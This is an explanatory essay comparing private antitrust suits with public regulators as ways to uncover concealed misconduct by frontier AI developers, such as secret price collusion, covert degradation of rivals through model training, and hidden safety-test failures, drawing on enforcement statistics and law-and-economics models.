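# Private suits or public regulators: which better catches hidden misconduct by frontier AI developers

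## Who enforces competition law and what counts as hidden misconduct by an AI developer

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, protects rivalry between firms. Competitors may not agree to restrain competition, for instance by fixing prices or dividing up customers. A firm with market power, roughly the ability to raise prices without losing its customers to rivals, may not abuse that power to shut rivals out. Most countries also let an authority block mergers that would weaken competition.

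Government bodies investigate and punish violations of competition law, and people and firms harmed by a violation can sue. How to divide enforcement between them has long been debated, and the question is harder when violations are difficult to see. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models (statutes on frontier AI define the term by computing power and revenue). It can hide misconduct in model weights, training data or internal test logs that customers and rivals never see. Whether authorities or injured parties are more likely to uncover it depends on what each can do at each stage of a case.

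### What the law forbids

The main American statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the Act makes it a felony for competitors to agree to fix prices, rig bids or allocate customers. It also makes it a crime to monopolize a market, though prosecutors have nearly always treated monopolization as a civil matter. Merely being a monopolist is not an offence, so a firm that wins the whole market with a better product has not broken the law. The Clayton Act of 1914 added limits on mergers and on some exclusive contracts. In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU covers agreements and Article 102 covers abuse of a dominant position. The UK's Competition Act 1998 uses nearly the same wording.

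Despite its name, unfair competition law is separate from competition law. It prohibits deceptive or unlawful business practices, and a plaintiff or authority using it need not show market power or an agreement between rivals, so even a tiny company that lies about its product can breach it. The wording of the Federal Trade Commission Act causes some confusion because it bans both "unfair methods of competition", which include cartels and monopolies, and deceptive practices. Only the ban on deceptive practices is unfair competition law as the term is used below.

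The two bodies of law also differ in who can use them. The Clayton Act contains a private right of action, a provision that lets private persons, as well as the government, sue for breach of a statute. Under the text published by GovInfo, anyone "injured in his business or property" by an antitrust violation can sue. Individuals and businesses cannot sue under the Federal Trade Commission Act, according to a guide from the FTC, the agency that enforces it.

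### Two routes of enforcement

Public enforcement is investigation and punishment by a government body, such as a competition authority or an attorney general. Private enforcement is a lawsuit by a person or firm that claims harm from a violation and wants damages or a court order. In a stand-alone suit, the plaintiff has to establish the violation from scratch. In a follow-on suit, the plaintiff relies on a violation that a public authority has already established. The distinction matters for hidden misconduct because a follow-on plaintiff depends on someone else to uncover it.

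| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may act | Justice Department, FTC, state attorneys general; injured persons and firms | European Commission, national authorities; injured persons and firms, in national courts | Competition and Markets Authority, sector regulators; injured persons and firms |
| Powers of investigation | Authorities: compulsory demands for documents and testimony, searches in criminal cases. Private parties: broad discovery | Authorities: information requests, unannounced inspections. Private parties: narrower disclosure by court order | Authorities: information requests, unannounced inspections. Private parties: disclosure by court order |
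| Sanctions | Criminal fines, prison, court orders, treble damages | Fines up to 10% of worldwide turnover, orders, single damages | Fines up to 10% of worldwide turnover, prison for cartel offences, single damages |
| Class actions | Opt-out, if a court certifies the class | Varies by member state; some allow opt-out | Opt-in or opt-out, if the Competition Appeal Tribunal certifies the class |
| Costs | Each side pays its own, but a winning plaintiff recovers its fees | Loser usually pays; national rules vary | Loser usually pays |

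Discovery requires one party to a suit to give documents and testimony to the other, and it is broader in American courts than anywhere else. Treble damages give a successful plaintiff three times its loss. An opt-out class action covers everyone in the harmed group except those who ask to leave, so millions of small losses can add up to one large case.

Together these rules make the American private route unusually strong. Kovacic (2003), then general counsel of the FTC, called it the world's most ambitious experiment of its kind. A private plaintiff needs no permission from the government, and the government has no right of first refusal over the case. Judges must treble the damages even when they think the conduct was not egregious. Only a winning plaintiff can recover legal costs from the other side. Britain has moved some way in this direction, but no class there won a competition case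 fought to judgment until 2025.

Private suits make up nearly all antitrust cases filed in U.S. federal courts. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts––Civil Cases Commenced, by Basis of Jurisdiction* lists 591 antitrust cases for the year to 30 September 2025. Of these, 572 (about 97%) were private. The federal government was the plaintiff in 12 and the defendant in seven.

The private figure probably includes suits by state attorneys general, because the judiciary separates out only cases in which the United States is a party. Lancieri (2025) reports in *Rethinking the Key Role of Private Antitrust Enforcement* that all the states together started about a dozen antitrust cases a year before the pandemic. Counting those cases as public would leave the private share near 95%. Lancieri, who counts state suits as public, reports that private cases already outnumbered public ones by 2 to 1 in the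 1940s and 15 to 1 in the 1970s.

The total number of antitrust filings varies widely. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts––Civil Cases Commenced, by Nature of Suit* lists 346 for 2022 and 800 for 2024. The latest figure, in U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile*, is 784 for the year to 30 June 2026, and it does not separate private suits from public ones.

The 97% is a share of civil suits, so it does not measure what share of violations private parties uncover. One violation can produce many suits. A single cartel among makers of electrical equipment led to almost 2,000 in the early 1960s, as Lancieri recounts. The *2025 Antitrust Annual Report* from Hausfeld, a law firm that represents claimants, lists only 135 federal class action filings for 2025 after consolidation, and $6.7 billion in settlements that year. The judiciary's civil count also leaves out criminal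 cartel prosecutions and the cases that the FTC brings before its own administrative judges.

Public regulators bring so few cases that a change of policy can shift the total a lot. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) found that the Justice Department filed half as many new cases in 2025 as in 2024, in a year when the government often preferred to negotiate settlements. None of these counts shows who discovered the violation.

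### Five steps, and where concealment bites

Kovacic divides law enforcement into four functions: monitoring, prosecuting, adjudicating and imposing sanctions. For hidden misconduct, monitoring is too coarse a category. Seeing an odd effect is one achievement and realizing that somebody may have broken the law is another, and neither puts a document in anyone's hands. A finer division has five steps:

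1. Noticing. Someone observes an effect, such as a price that will not fall or a product that suddenly stops selling.
2. Suspecting a violation. The observer connects the effect with possible unlawful conduct, and not just with chance, rising costs or a better competitor.
3. Getting evidence. An investigator or plaintiff obtains the messages, code, logs or testimony that would settle the matter.
4. Proving it. A court or authority finds, on that evidence, that the conduct happened and was illegal.
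5. Imposing a sanction. The violator pays a fine or damages, changes its conduct under an order, or (for individuals) goes to prison.

One of Kovacic's examples illustrates the early steps. A company that buys an industrial input notices that its suppliers refuse to sell in certain areas. If it then guesses that the suppliers have secretly agreed to divide the market by area, it suspects a violation, but it still has no evidence of an agreement.

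A sanction follows only if every step succeeds, so its probability is the product of five probabilities, each conditional on the step before. In an invented example, the probabilities for an exclusive contract that a company publishes on its website might be 1.0, 0.8, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, which multiply to about 32%. If the company hid the same arrangement, the first three might fall to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 while the last two stayed the same. The product would then be about 2%, a sixteenfold drop, and trebling the damages would make up for only a factor of three.

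Concealment therefore interferes most with noticing, suspecting and getting evidence. It can also make proof harder, because a developer may have replaced the model version at issue months before anyone sued, and experts must then reconstruct how the retired system behaved. It affects the sanction step less, though not knowing when the misconduct began makes a plaintiff's loss harder to calculate. Sometimes an insider completes the first three steps at once by disclosing everything. Authorities encourage this through leniency, which is immunity or a reduced penalty for a cartel member that reports the cartel.

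### Three kinds of hidden misconduct

Hidden misconduct is unlawful conduct that a company conceals and that outsiders cannot see in ordinary use of its product. A published contract term that locks customers in may be illegal, but it is not hidden, because anyone can read it. At a frontier developer, hidden misconduct could take at least three forms, which are difficult to enforce against at different steps.

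The most familiar kind of hidden misconduct is secret collusion between developers. Suppose the sales chiefs of two companies agree in a private chat that neither will sell access to its best model below a certain price per million tokens (the fragments of text by which developers bill for usage). Customers can see both prices but not the agreement, and they have little reason to suspect one, because two rivals may lawfully arrive at similar prices by watching each other. If the chat surfaces, proof is comparatively simple, because American courts condemn price-fixing without asking whether it did harm in the particular case.

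A developer can secretly exclude rivals by making a model or ranking system disfavour what they sell. For example, a developer that sells cloud hosting might also own the dominant coding assistant. Its engineers could adjust the assistant's training so that it recommends a competing host less often and writes slightly worse code for customers who choose that host anyway. The competitor would lose sign-ups but might struggle to tell why, because the assistant's answers vary from one request to the next and the competitor's own product may have got worse.

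Exposing the conduct would not necessarily decide a case of this sort. The developer must also have market power, and even then American law is lenient. According to Lancieri, the Supreme Court's 2004 *Trinko* decision, in a customer's suit against Verizon, left dominant companies with almost no duty to deal with independent competitors. A plaintiff would therefore have to argue that degrading a rival's product is worse than declining to help it. European law is stricter. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice upheld a €2.4 billion fine on Google for favouring its own shopping service in search results.

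The remaining form is secret safety failure, in which a developer hides a failed test or an incident from the public while selling the product as safe. Suppose pre-release tests show that a hospital model misstates drug doses in one answer out of fifty. Managers leave the result out of the published safety report and advertise the model as thoroughly tested. A doctor who uses it sees fluent and mostly correct answers. When a patient is harmed, the error looks like a one-off, and the record of the failed test is stored on the developer's servers.

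### Why a hidden safety failure is rarely an antitrust case

Competition law mostly doesn't cover the hospital example, though it might look like the gravest of the three. The developer deceived its customers, but it made no agreement with a rival and shut nobody out of the market.

Even if a plaintiff tied the safety failure to an antitrust violation, say by showing that the developer had grown through an illegal merger, the suit would probably fail under the antitrust injury rule in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brunswick Corp. v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat, Inc.* (1977). Brunswick made bowling equipment and sold much of it on credit. When the bowling boom ended and its customers stopped paying, it began taking over their failing bowling centers, 222 of them in seven years. Three competing centers sued. They argued that a very large company had illegally bought its way into a market of small firms,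 and that the failing centers would otherwise have closed and their customers gone elsewhere. A jury put the lost profits at $2,358,030, and the trial judge trebled the award.

The Supreme Court threw out the damages, even though it assumed that the acquisitions might well have been illegal and that they had cost the plaintiffs money. The justices held that plaintiffs must also show "injury of the type the antitrust laws were intended to prevent", and that the injury must flow from whatever makes the conduct unlawful. The bowling centers were complaining that Brunswick had kept competitors in business. They would have lost the same income if the failing centers had found new loans or if a small company had bought them, and neither would have been illegal.

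The same comparison rules out most safety claims. The patient who received the wrong dose would have suffered the same harm from the same model if its developer had been one of fifty equal competitors. The injury comes from a defect and a lie about it, not from reduced competition. In *Cargill v. Monfort* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court held that private plaintiffs must meet the antitrust injury test even when they seek a court order instead of money. The test is part of standing, a person's legal entitlement to bring a particular claim, and it applies only to private plaintiffs. A public authority can challenge an illegal merger without having suffered any injury, but it still needs a competition violation, and a concealed test result by itself is not one.

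A rival developer has a somewhat better argument than the patient. If it paid for careful testing and lost contracts to a competitor that only pretended to test carefully, the deception distorted competition in an everyday sense. But several American appeals courts presume that false advertising alone does little harm to competition as a whole. The rival's more natural claim is for false advertising, under unfair competition law.

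There are exceptions. If several developers agreed to hide test results or hold back on safety features, they would also be colluding in secret. In a similar case in the car industry, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million in 2021 for colluding with Daimler to avoid competing on how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust gases. European competition law may also cover some safety breaches by a single dominant developer. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that a competition authority may consider a breach of data protection rules when deciding whether a dominant firm has abused its position. This reasoning has not been tested on breaches of AI safety rules.

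Outside those exceptions, a case over a hidden safety failure has to rely on unfair competition law, consumer protection law or product liability law, which covers compensation for harm from defective products. Each has its own rules about who may sue. A competitor that could bring an antitrust claim over secret exclusion may have no claim over a concealed test failure unless it can show that it lost business because of the deception.

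## The case for enforcement by injured parties

Supporters of private suits mostly argue that someone who can collect damages has a reason to look for violations, and that a firm that trades in a market every day is more likely to see one than an official who watches the whole economy. Suits also compensate victims, but the economic argument does not depend on this.

### Paying enforcers out of the penalty

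The modern version of the argument starts with Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*. Their main worry was bribery. They proposed that private individuals and firms investigate offences, bring the cases (criminal ones included) and live off the penalties. The reasoning has five premises:

1. A public enforcer usually gains little from any one conviction.
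2. An offender will pay anything up to the fine to escape it. If the fine is $10 million and an official drops the case for $1 million, both come out ahead, and the next offender reckons with a penalty of only $1 million.
3. An enforcer who keeps the whole fine has no reason to take a bribe. He would want at least $10 million, and the offender won't pay more than that.
4. Anyone may compete for the fine, and whoever first proves the offence collects it. Enforcement then doesn't depend on the energy of one office.
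5. An enforcer who loses must pay the defendant's legal costs, which makes baseless accusations expensive.

Becker and Stigler concluded that competing private enforcers could deter offences as well as the best public system would.

The proposal had precedents. Landes and Posner (1974) point out in *The Private Enforcement of Law* that England used a similar system for centuries. It had no public prosecutors, and Parliament and the towns paid bounties for convictions or split the fine with the enforcer. They also see the essential features of the proposal in the American antitrust class action, though the fifth premise fails there because of the one-way rule on legal costs.

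Landes and Posner criticized private enforcement as wasteful. In their model, a larger fine always raises the probability that private enforcers catch an offender, because it pays for more searching. But the point of a very high fine is to deter people while spending little on enforcement. Their objection seems weaker for well-hidden offences, where the usual complaint is that nobody is searching hard enough.

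Hidden misconduct is a bigger problem for the fourth premise. According to Garoupa and Klerman, in *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement*, competition between enforcers defeats bribery only when many of them know about the offence, because an offender who buys off one still faces the others. If only one enforcer knows, and would earn less from prosecuting than the offender would lose, both can gain from a payoff. A settlement with an AI developer could legally have the same effect. Suppose a single business customer discovers that the developer has been degrading its service. The customer can claim only its own losses, which may be a small part of what the developer owes everybody. A confidential settlement satisfies the customer, and the other victims never learn that they have a claim.

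### Rivals who know more than the government

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2008), in *Private v. public antitrust enforcement*, modelled the choice between the two routes as a game with three players: a firm, its rival and the government. It has six steps:

1. Chance offers the firm an opportunity. With probability *p* it is an efficient action that benefits consumers, and otherwise it is an antitrust violation.
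2. The firm takes the opportunity or leaves it. Taking it shifts an amount of profit *T* from the rival to the firm, whether or not the action is legal.
3. The rival learns for certain which kind of action it was. The government gets only a signal, which is right with probability *q* (more than one half, less than one).
4. The rival can complain to the government for free, so a complaint proves nothing. If the signal points to a violation, the government decides whether to sue.
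5. If the government does not sue, the rival decides whether to do so itself.
6. The court reaches the correct verdict with probability *r*, also above one half. After a guilty verdict the firm repays *T* and undoes the action.

The rival compares its legal costs with what it can expect to win, which is *rT* from a guilty firm and, because courts make mistakes, (1 − *r*)*T* from an innocent one. If its costs lie between these two amounts, it sues only over real violations. If its costs are lower than both, it sues whenever the firm does something that takes business from it, including becoming more efficient.

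Some invented numbers show how much depends on the court. Let *T* be $10 million, and let a suit cost the rival $2 million, the firm $8 million and the government $3 million. Half of the opportunities are efficient and would add $20 million to social welfare (the sum of everyone's gains and losses), while the other half would subtract $20 million. The government's signal is right 80% of the time. The formulas of McAfee and colleagues then give these results:

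| | Court right 90% of the time | Court right 70% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rival's expected award against a guilty firm | $9 million | $7 million |
| Rival's expected award against an innocent firm | $1 million | $3 million |
| When the rival sues | Only over violations | Over any action |
| What the firm does | Takes only efficient actions | Takes no action at all |
| Expected welfare, private and public suits | $10 million | $0 |
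| Expected welfare, public suits only | $8.4 million | $6.7 million |

Allowing private suits produces the best possible outcome with the accurate court, and nobody has to sue. With the less accurate court, the suits deter the firm from improving its product. Allowing them would then make society better off only if the government had to spend at least about $9 million per suit, three times the assumed amount. The model's general result is that private suits always help if courts are accurate enough, and otherwise help only if the government enforces badly enough.

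The fear of strategic suits has some basis. McAfee and colleagues cite Utah Pie, a Salt Lake City company that sued three much larger national competitors entering its market and won in the Supreme Court in 1967. Targets of hostile takeovers also bring antitrust suits to buy time. The antitrust injury rule, which the Court adopted in 1977, now screens out some claims by firms that merely dislike competition.

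Treble damages make strategic suits more tempting. If the accurate court in the example trebled the award, the rival could expect $3 million from suing an innocent firm, more than its costs, and the firm would again give up efficient actions. McAfee and colleagues propose that the defendant pay the multiplied sum but the plaintiff receive only part of it. If the rival kept half of the $30 million and the treasury took the rest, the rival would again sue only over violations.

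In the model, a public system could do as well as private suits by charging complainants. A rival that had to pay, say, $1.5 million to trigger a government suit would pay only if it knew the violation was real. But the scheme fails if the rival can also sue on its own, because the government leaves enforcement to the rival, which then has no reason to pay. The model also doesn't support abolishing public enforcement, because keeping a public authority never lowers welfare, and it helps when a private suit would cost more than the rival could hope to win.

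McAfee and colleagues acknowledge two limits that matter for hidden misconduct. A competitor outside a price-fixing agreement may profit from the higher prices and keep quiet, and a competitor that the violation has driven out of business may not be around to sue.

Another difficulty is that step 3 assumes the rival knows for certain what the firm did. If the rival only suspects a violation, suing still pays in the example with the accurate court, provided the rival thinks a violation is more than 12.5% likely. But if concealment raises the rival's costs from $2 million to $6 million, that threshold rises to 62.5%. A rival laboratory that can test only a competitor's finished product may rarely be that confident.

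### When the authority cannot or will not act

Private plaintiffs are also useful because they don't answer to the government. Kovacic notes that a system with only public enforcement may fail if the prosecutor is slothful, corrupt or short of resources, and that private rights of action can serve as an antidote to all of these. Lancieri calls private suits a partial insurance against weak or captured public enforcement. (An authority is captured when it serves the companies it should be policing.)

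This might apply to AI. A government may depend on a developer's models for its own work, or may regard the developer as a national asset in a race with other countries. Ministers could then discourage an investigation without anyone taking a bribe. A competitor that had lost money could still sue.

The independence argument depends on courts being more honest than the authority. Grajzl and Baniak (2015), in *Private Enforcement, Corruption, and Antitrust Design*, examined what happens when they are not. Their model also has a firm and a rival, but the authority investigates with a fixed probability rather than strategically. When nobody takes bribes, the threat of a private suit deters moderately profitable violations that public enforcement alone does not. Very profitable violations still happen, but private suits bring more of them to court, which is worthwhile if the harm is large compared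 with the legal costs.

When officials take bribes, neither system deters violations. A firm under public investigation bribes its way out. When a rival sues privately, both sides offer bribes, and the outcome depends on whom the adjudicator favours. If he favours the defendant, or treats both sides' bribes equally, the rival expects to spend as much on bribes as it could win. It therefore never sues, and private enforcement adds no deterrence.

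The result reverses if the adjudicator strongly favours plaintiffs. The rival then sues whether or not the firm broke the law, and private suits raise welfare if a violation does enough harm. Suppose the two sides' legal costs total $6 million and the defendant must pay twice the plaintiff's bribe to match it. The firm then loses 75% of the time under Grajzl and Baniak's formula, and private suits raise welfare if the violation does more than $8 million of harm. With an honest court that convicted only 60% of guilty firms, the harm would have to exceed $10 million. Corruption can thus make private suits relatively more valuable, but only because a biased adjudicator happens to convict more guilty firms.

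These findings mostly concern countries where bribery is pervasive. Grajzl and Baniak did not model a captured agency alongside honest courts, the situation defenders of private suits usually have in mind. Their results do suggest that private suits offer little protection against a corrupted agency if the same influence has also corrupted the judges.

### Making small losses worth suing over

Many violations cost each victim very little. Ginsburg and Brannon (2005) list legal costs, the chance of winning and the damages available among the factors that affect a private suit. For an individual consumer, the legal costs usually far exceed the expected damages.

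Suppose two AI developers secretly agree on prices and overcharge two million subscribers by $40 each, or $80 million in total. One subscriber's claim is worth $120 after damages are trebled. With a 30% chance of winning, its expected value is $36, which is too little to justify hiring lawyers and economists.

An opt-out class action combines all the claims into one case worth $240 million. A law firm takes the case for a contingency fee, so it gets a share of the money if the case succeeds and nothing if it fails. At 25%, the fee would be $60 million. With a 30% chance of success, the firm's expected fee is $18 million, so it is willing to spend $10 million on the case.

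Each part of the arrangement matters. With single damages the expected fee drops to $6 million, and the firm turns the case down. If subscribers had to sign up and only 5% did, the expected fee would be $900,000 even with trebling. (In practice most such cases settle for much less than the full trebled loss, and courts review the fees.)

The arrangement also pays for a limited amount of searching. If the law firm spends $500,000 on each lead and one lead in ten turns into a case, the search costs $5 million per case, leaving $3 million of expected profit. If the violations are better hidden and only one lead in twenty turns into a case, the firm loses money and stops looking. Successful firms can spread that risk over many cases. By 2003, Kovacic thought that plaintiffs' lawyers in antitrust cases had become so skilled and well financed that they were an even match for the defendants.

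### Who would notice at a frontier developer

The main objection to enforcement by injured parties is that victims of hidden misconduct don't know they are victims. Multiplying damages by any amount doesn't help the two million subscribers if they don't know that anything happened.

Defenders of private enforcement reply that better-informed outsiders will notice what subscribers miss. McAfee and colleagues quote the economist Steven Shavell, who argued that a regulator would have to watch an industry almost continuously to know as much as its firms do. They also cite the legal scholar Joseph Brodley, who thought competitors made ideal litigants because they have the skill, industry knowledge and motivation. Specialist law firms can collect complaints from several companies and pay for statistical work that no single complainant would do.

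At a frontier developer, the best-placed outsiders would probably be these:

| Outsider | Can observe | Usually cannot observe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Businesses that build products on the developer's models | Prices, outages, refusals, and the quality of answers to any question they choose to repeat | Training decisions, hidden instructions to the model, other customers' terms, internal test results |
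| Cloud partners that rent computers to the developer | How much computing power it uses and when, and the terms it offers them | What it trains or tests on those computers, and its talks with other companies |
| Rival laboratories | Lost contracts, published test scores, the behaviour of released models, what careful testing costs | Unreleased models, test logs, the reasons for a design choice |

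Business customers can detect some signs of hidden misconduct by running their own tests. Suppose a coding assistant's code works 80% of the time for its developer's own cloud host and 76% of the time for a competitor's. A customer that ran about 1,700 test tasks for each host would have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual standard of statistical significance. A company that already sends the assistant thousands of requests a day could run that many. But the test wouldn't show whether the gap was deliberate, because the assistant may have seen fewer examples of code for the competitor's smaller host during training.

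Collusion is harder to spot from outside. A large customer that negotiates with several developers might notice that they all withdrew their discounts in the same week, but higher chip prices could also explain this.

Informed outsiders may also have reasons to stay quiet. A start-up whose product runs on the developer's model risks its own business by suing. Cloud companies often own part of the developer they would be suing. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Rival laboratories have the clearest motive to sue over secret exclusion, but they would gain from price-fixing between two other developers, and they may not want to invite questions about their own practices.

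If a developer hides a safety failure, outsiders could find the defect but not the concealment. If the hospital model gets one drug dose in fifty wrong, a rival laboratory or a careful hospital could ask it 5,000 dosing questions and expect about 100 errors. That would be good evidence that the model is unsafe, but it would not show that the developer's managers had seen the same result before release and left it out of the safety report.

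## The case for enforcement by public authorities

An inspector with a legal right to read the developer's test logs could find the missing dosing result before any patient came to harm. Supporters of public enforcement think such powers matter most when a violation is well hidden. They also argue that profit is a poor guide to how much enforcement society needs and which cases are worth bringing.

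### Too much private enforcement, or too little

Landes and Posner's overenforcement argument starts from the idea that the state can save money by catching fewer offenders and fining them more. Suppose a violation does $10 million of harm. The state can deter it by catching every offender and fining each one $10 million, or by catching one in ten and fining each of those $100 million. An offender who cares only about the average outcome expects to lose $10 million either way, but catching one in ten takes far less searching.

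The saving disappears if private enforcers keep the fine, because new firms join the search for $100 million per conviction until the industry spends as much on enforcement as it collects in fines. Landes and Posner added that this did not establish a case for public enforcement, because they had compared private enforcers with an ideal authority rather than a real one.

Polinsky (1979), in *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about very harmful offences. Private enforcers have to cover their costs out of fines, whereas a public authority can run at a loss. If enforcement works so well that hardly anyone offends, private enforcers collect too little in fines to stay in business.

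His model gives the following results for a hypothetical industry of 100 companies, each worth $100 million. Every company has one chance to break the law, and the possible gains are spread evenly between zero and $100 million. An offender that gets caught loses everything. Catching all offenders would cost $2.5 billion, and catching fewer would cost proportionally less.

If enforcers catch 75% of offenders, the 25 companies with the most to gain still break the law. The enforcers catch about 19 of them, collect about $1.9 billion and spend as much. Searching more would lose money, so competing private enforcers stop at 75%, however much harm the violations do.

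| Harm per violation | Best detection rate for society | Net loss at that rate | Private detection rate | Net loss at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $80 million | 55% | $1.5 billion | 75% | $1.7 billion |
| $125 million | 100% | $2.5 billion | 75% | $2.8 billion |
| $300 million | 100% | $2.5 billion | 75% | $7.2 billion |

(The net loss is the harm plus the cost of enforcement, minus what the offenders gain.)

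Private enforcers search too much when a violation costs society $80 million, as Landes and Posner predicted, and far too little when it costs $300 million. At $300 million, a public authority would still do better even if searching cost it twice as much.

Treble damages wouldn't help here, because each company has only $100 million to pay. The state could top up the reward, but to reach 95% detection it would have to pay $500 million per conviction, five times the fine. Polinsky warns that enforcers who earn more than the fine have an incentive to fabricate offences. Paying them for the violations they deter would avoid this, but he thinks it may be impossible to verify claims of deterrence for concealed offences like price-fixing.

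Unlike Polinsky's enforcers, real antitrust plaintiffs sue for damages, which rise with the harm. The shortage of private enforcement should therefore be worst when the harm exceeds what the defendant can pay.

Landes and Posner also argued that the victim of a broken contract knows who broke it, and the victim of an accident usually knows who caused it, so contract and accident law can do without a permanent investigative staff. Most crimes, they added, can be concealed, so someone has to spend heavily to find the offender. One large organization also seems to save the most at the investigation stage, since two enforcers auditing the same taxpayer would duplicate each other's work. Ten customers who each hired experts to test the same coding assistant would also duplicate work.

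### Liability or regulation for a frontier developer

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared two ways of controlling dangerous activities. Under liability, whoever causes harm pays for it afterwards, usually because a victim sues. Under regulation, an authority sets safety requirements in advance. He argued that which works better depends on who knows about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run. Because he was writing about accidents, the comparison applies better to a hidden safety failure than to a secret cartel.

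A developer knows its own models better than any official does, which is usually a reason to favour liability, since a developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to use what it knows. McAfee and colleagues borrowed this argument when they quoted Shavell on how closely a regulator would have to watch an industry. But Shavell was comparing the regulator with the parties to the risky activity, and it doesn't follow that a rival or a customer knows what the developer knows.

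Rival laboratories have some of the developer's knowledge. They know what a thorough dosing test costs and how often similar models fail it, so they could tell a court what a careful developer would have done, but not what this developer did. A hospital may know better than either company how doctors use the model, but it knows even less than the rival about the testing. When the hidden fact is a failed test, only the developer knows about it, and the developer is the defendant. An inspector may be less skilled than a rival's engineers but can read the developer's test log.

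Even the developer may know less about a model's risks than Shavell's argument assumes. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes requiring frontier developers to get an authority's approval, argues that the possible harms of current models are hard to predict because the models are so poorly understood. Developers' private knowledge is then a weaker reason to prefer liability, and an authority that sees several developers' test results might learn more about some risks than any one of them.

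Developers' limited ability to pay for harm favors public regulation. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets, and each year there is a one in a thousand chance that its model causes $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the developer's expected liability is only $50 million because it can't lose more than its assets. If a precaution that removed the risk cost $200 million a year, it would be worthwhile for society, but the developer would save money by not taking it.

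Economists call an injurer judgment-proof if it cannot pay for all the harm it causes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites strong evidence of the effect from environmental liability and describes compulsory insurance as the standard remedy. An insurer that prices the risk correctly charges the developer for the expected harm every year, before any accident happens. The insurance has to be compulsory because a judgment-proof company gains nothing by insuring against losses it would never pay.

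*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) takes nuclear power as its model. Developers would be liable for critical AI accidents whether or not they were at fault, but only up to a cap, so that insurers could afford to cover them. The paper argues that the cap would not make developers careless, because insolvency already limits what they pay. An insurance requirement could restore part of the case for liability, though a public authority would have to check that developers complied. Insurers would also need a way to learn about tests that a developer hides.

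A frontier developer could escape suit if the harm were spread thinly over millions of people, appeared years later, or could not be traced to one model. *Certified Safe* adds that victims would find it extremely difficult to prove negligence. It also argues that courts are unlikely to hold a company liable if it used the industry's standard precautions, so companies have little reason to develop better ones.

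In theory, higher damages can make up for missed cases, but only if the developer can pay them. If a developer pays for only one harm in five, a court can multiply the damages by five. For a harm of $20 billion, the award would then be $100 billion, twice the assets of the developer in the example. The more harms a developer conceals, the larger the multiplier must be, and the less likely it is that the developer can pay the award.

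Liability again costs less to run. In *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, Shavell (2012) points out that regulators ordinarily check compliance whether or not harm has occurred, while courts examine a company's care only after an accident. Suppose inspecting each of ten frontier developers costs $5 million a year, or $50 million in total. If together they cause one serious accident a decade and the trial costs $40 million, liability costs an average of $4 million a year.

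That advantage is overwhelming with millions of car drivers, but it matters much less for a handful of developers whose mistakes could do enormous harm. In the example, inspections would pay for themselves if they prevented one $1 billion accident about every twenty years.

Shavell's 1983 comparison of liability and regulation concluded that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment should, in important ways, be regulated directly. Developing a frontier model that could cause very large and widespread harm seems to be such an activity. The argument is weaker for secret exclusion, because a cloud company that loses $50 million in sales has a concentrated loss and can afford to sue, and the developer can probably pay. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) found that using both is generally best, because regulators have too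 little information and liability alone deters too little.

### Inspection before harm or suspicion

Checking companies that have harmed nobody is expensive, but it can uncover misconduct that nobody has noticed. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission permanently stations inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, and they can ask to see maintenance records without waiting for an accident, a complaint or a suspicious reading. Private plaintiffs have no comparable power. A patient generally has to suffer harm before suing over a defective model, and gets discovery only after filing a complaint that plausibly alleges a violation.

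Within the five steps, an inspector can go straight to the evidence. The concealed violation in the earlier invented example had about a 2% chance of being punished. Suppose an authority inspects every frontier developer each year and finds the evidence half the time. If proof and a sanction are as likely as before, the chance of punishment rises to about 22%. If the authority can inspect only one developer in five each year, the chance is about 4.5%, still about twice the original.

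The 50% success rate is the doubtful part of this calculation. A developer may run thousands of tests on a model, and an inspector who doesn't know which ones matter could easily miss the failed dosing test. Managers who expect inspections may also stop writing things down, or stop running tests that could produce an awkward result. Approval rules of the kind proposed in *Certified Safe* partly address this by requiring the developer to produce evidence of safety before proceeding, but they don't guarantee that the evidence is complete.

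Competition authorities have less power than safety regulators to inspect companies without first suspecting wrongdoing. They can review large mergers before any harm occurs, and some can study an industry without suspecting anyone. In January 2024, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about investments and partnerships in AI. But the European Commission needs reasonable grounds for suspicion before it searches a company's offices for signs of a cartel. The argument from inspection is therefore strongest for hidden safety failures, and it applies only where a statute grants the power to inspect.

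### Why a profitable suit may not be a useful one

In *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive* (1997), Shavell made a more general argument against relying on plaintiffs. A plaintiff compares its own legal costs with what it expects to win, but society also bears the defendant's costs and the court's. The award only moves money between the parties, so the social benefit of a suit is mainly the harm that the threat of suits prevents. Plaintiffs can therefore bring more suits than is socially desirable, or fewer.

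Suppose a developer degrades its service and costs each of 5,000 small businesses $4,000, or $20 million altogether. If a suit costs $50,000 and no class action is possible, nobody sues, although the threat of suits might have persuaded the developer to spend $1 million on avoiding the problem. Now suppose a defect that no one could have prevented costs a cloud company $10 million, and the law makes the developer pay regardless of fault. The cloud company spends $2 million on a suit and the developer spends $6 million on its defense, so society loses $8 million in legal costs without preventing any harm.

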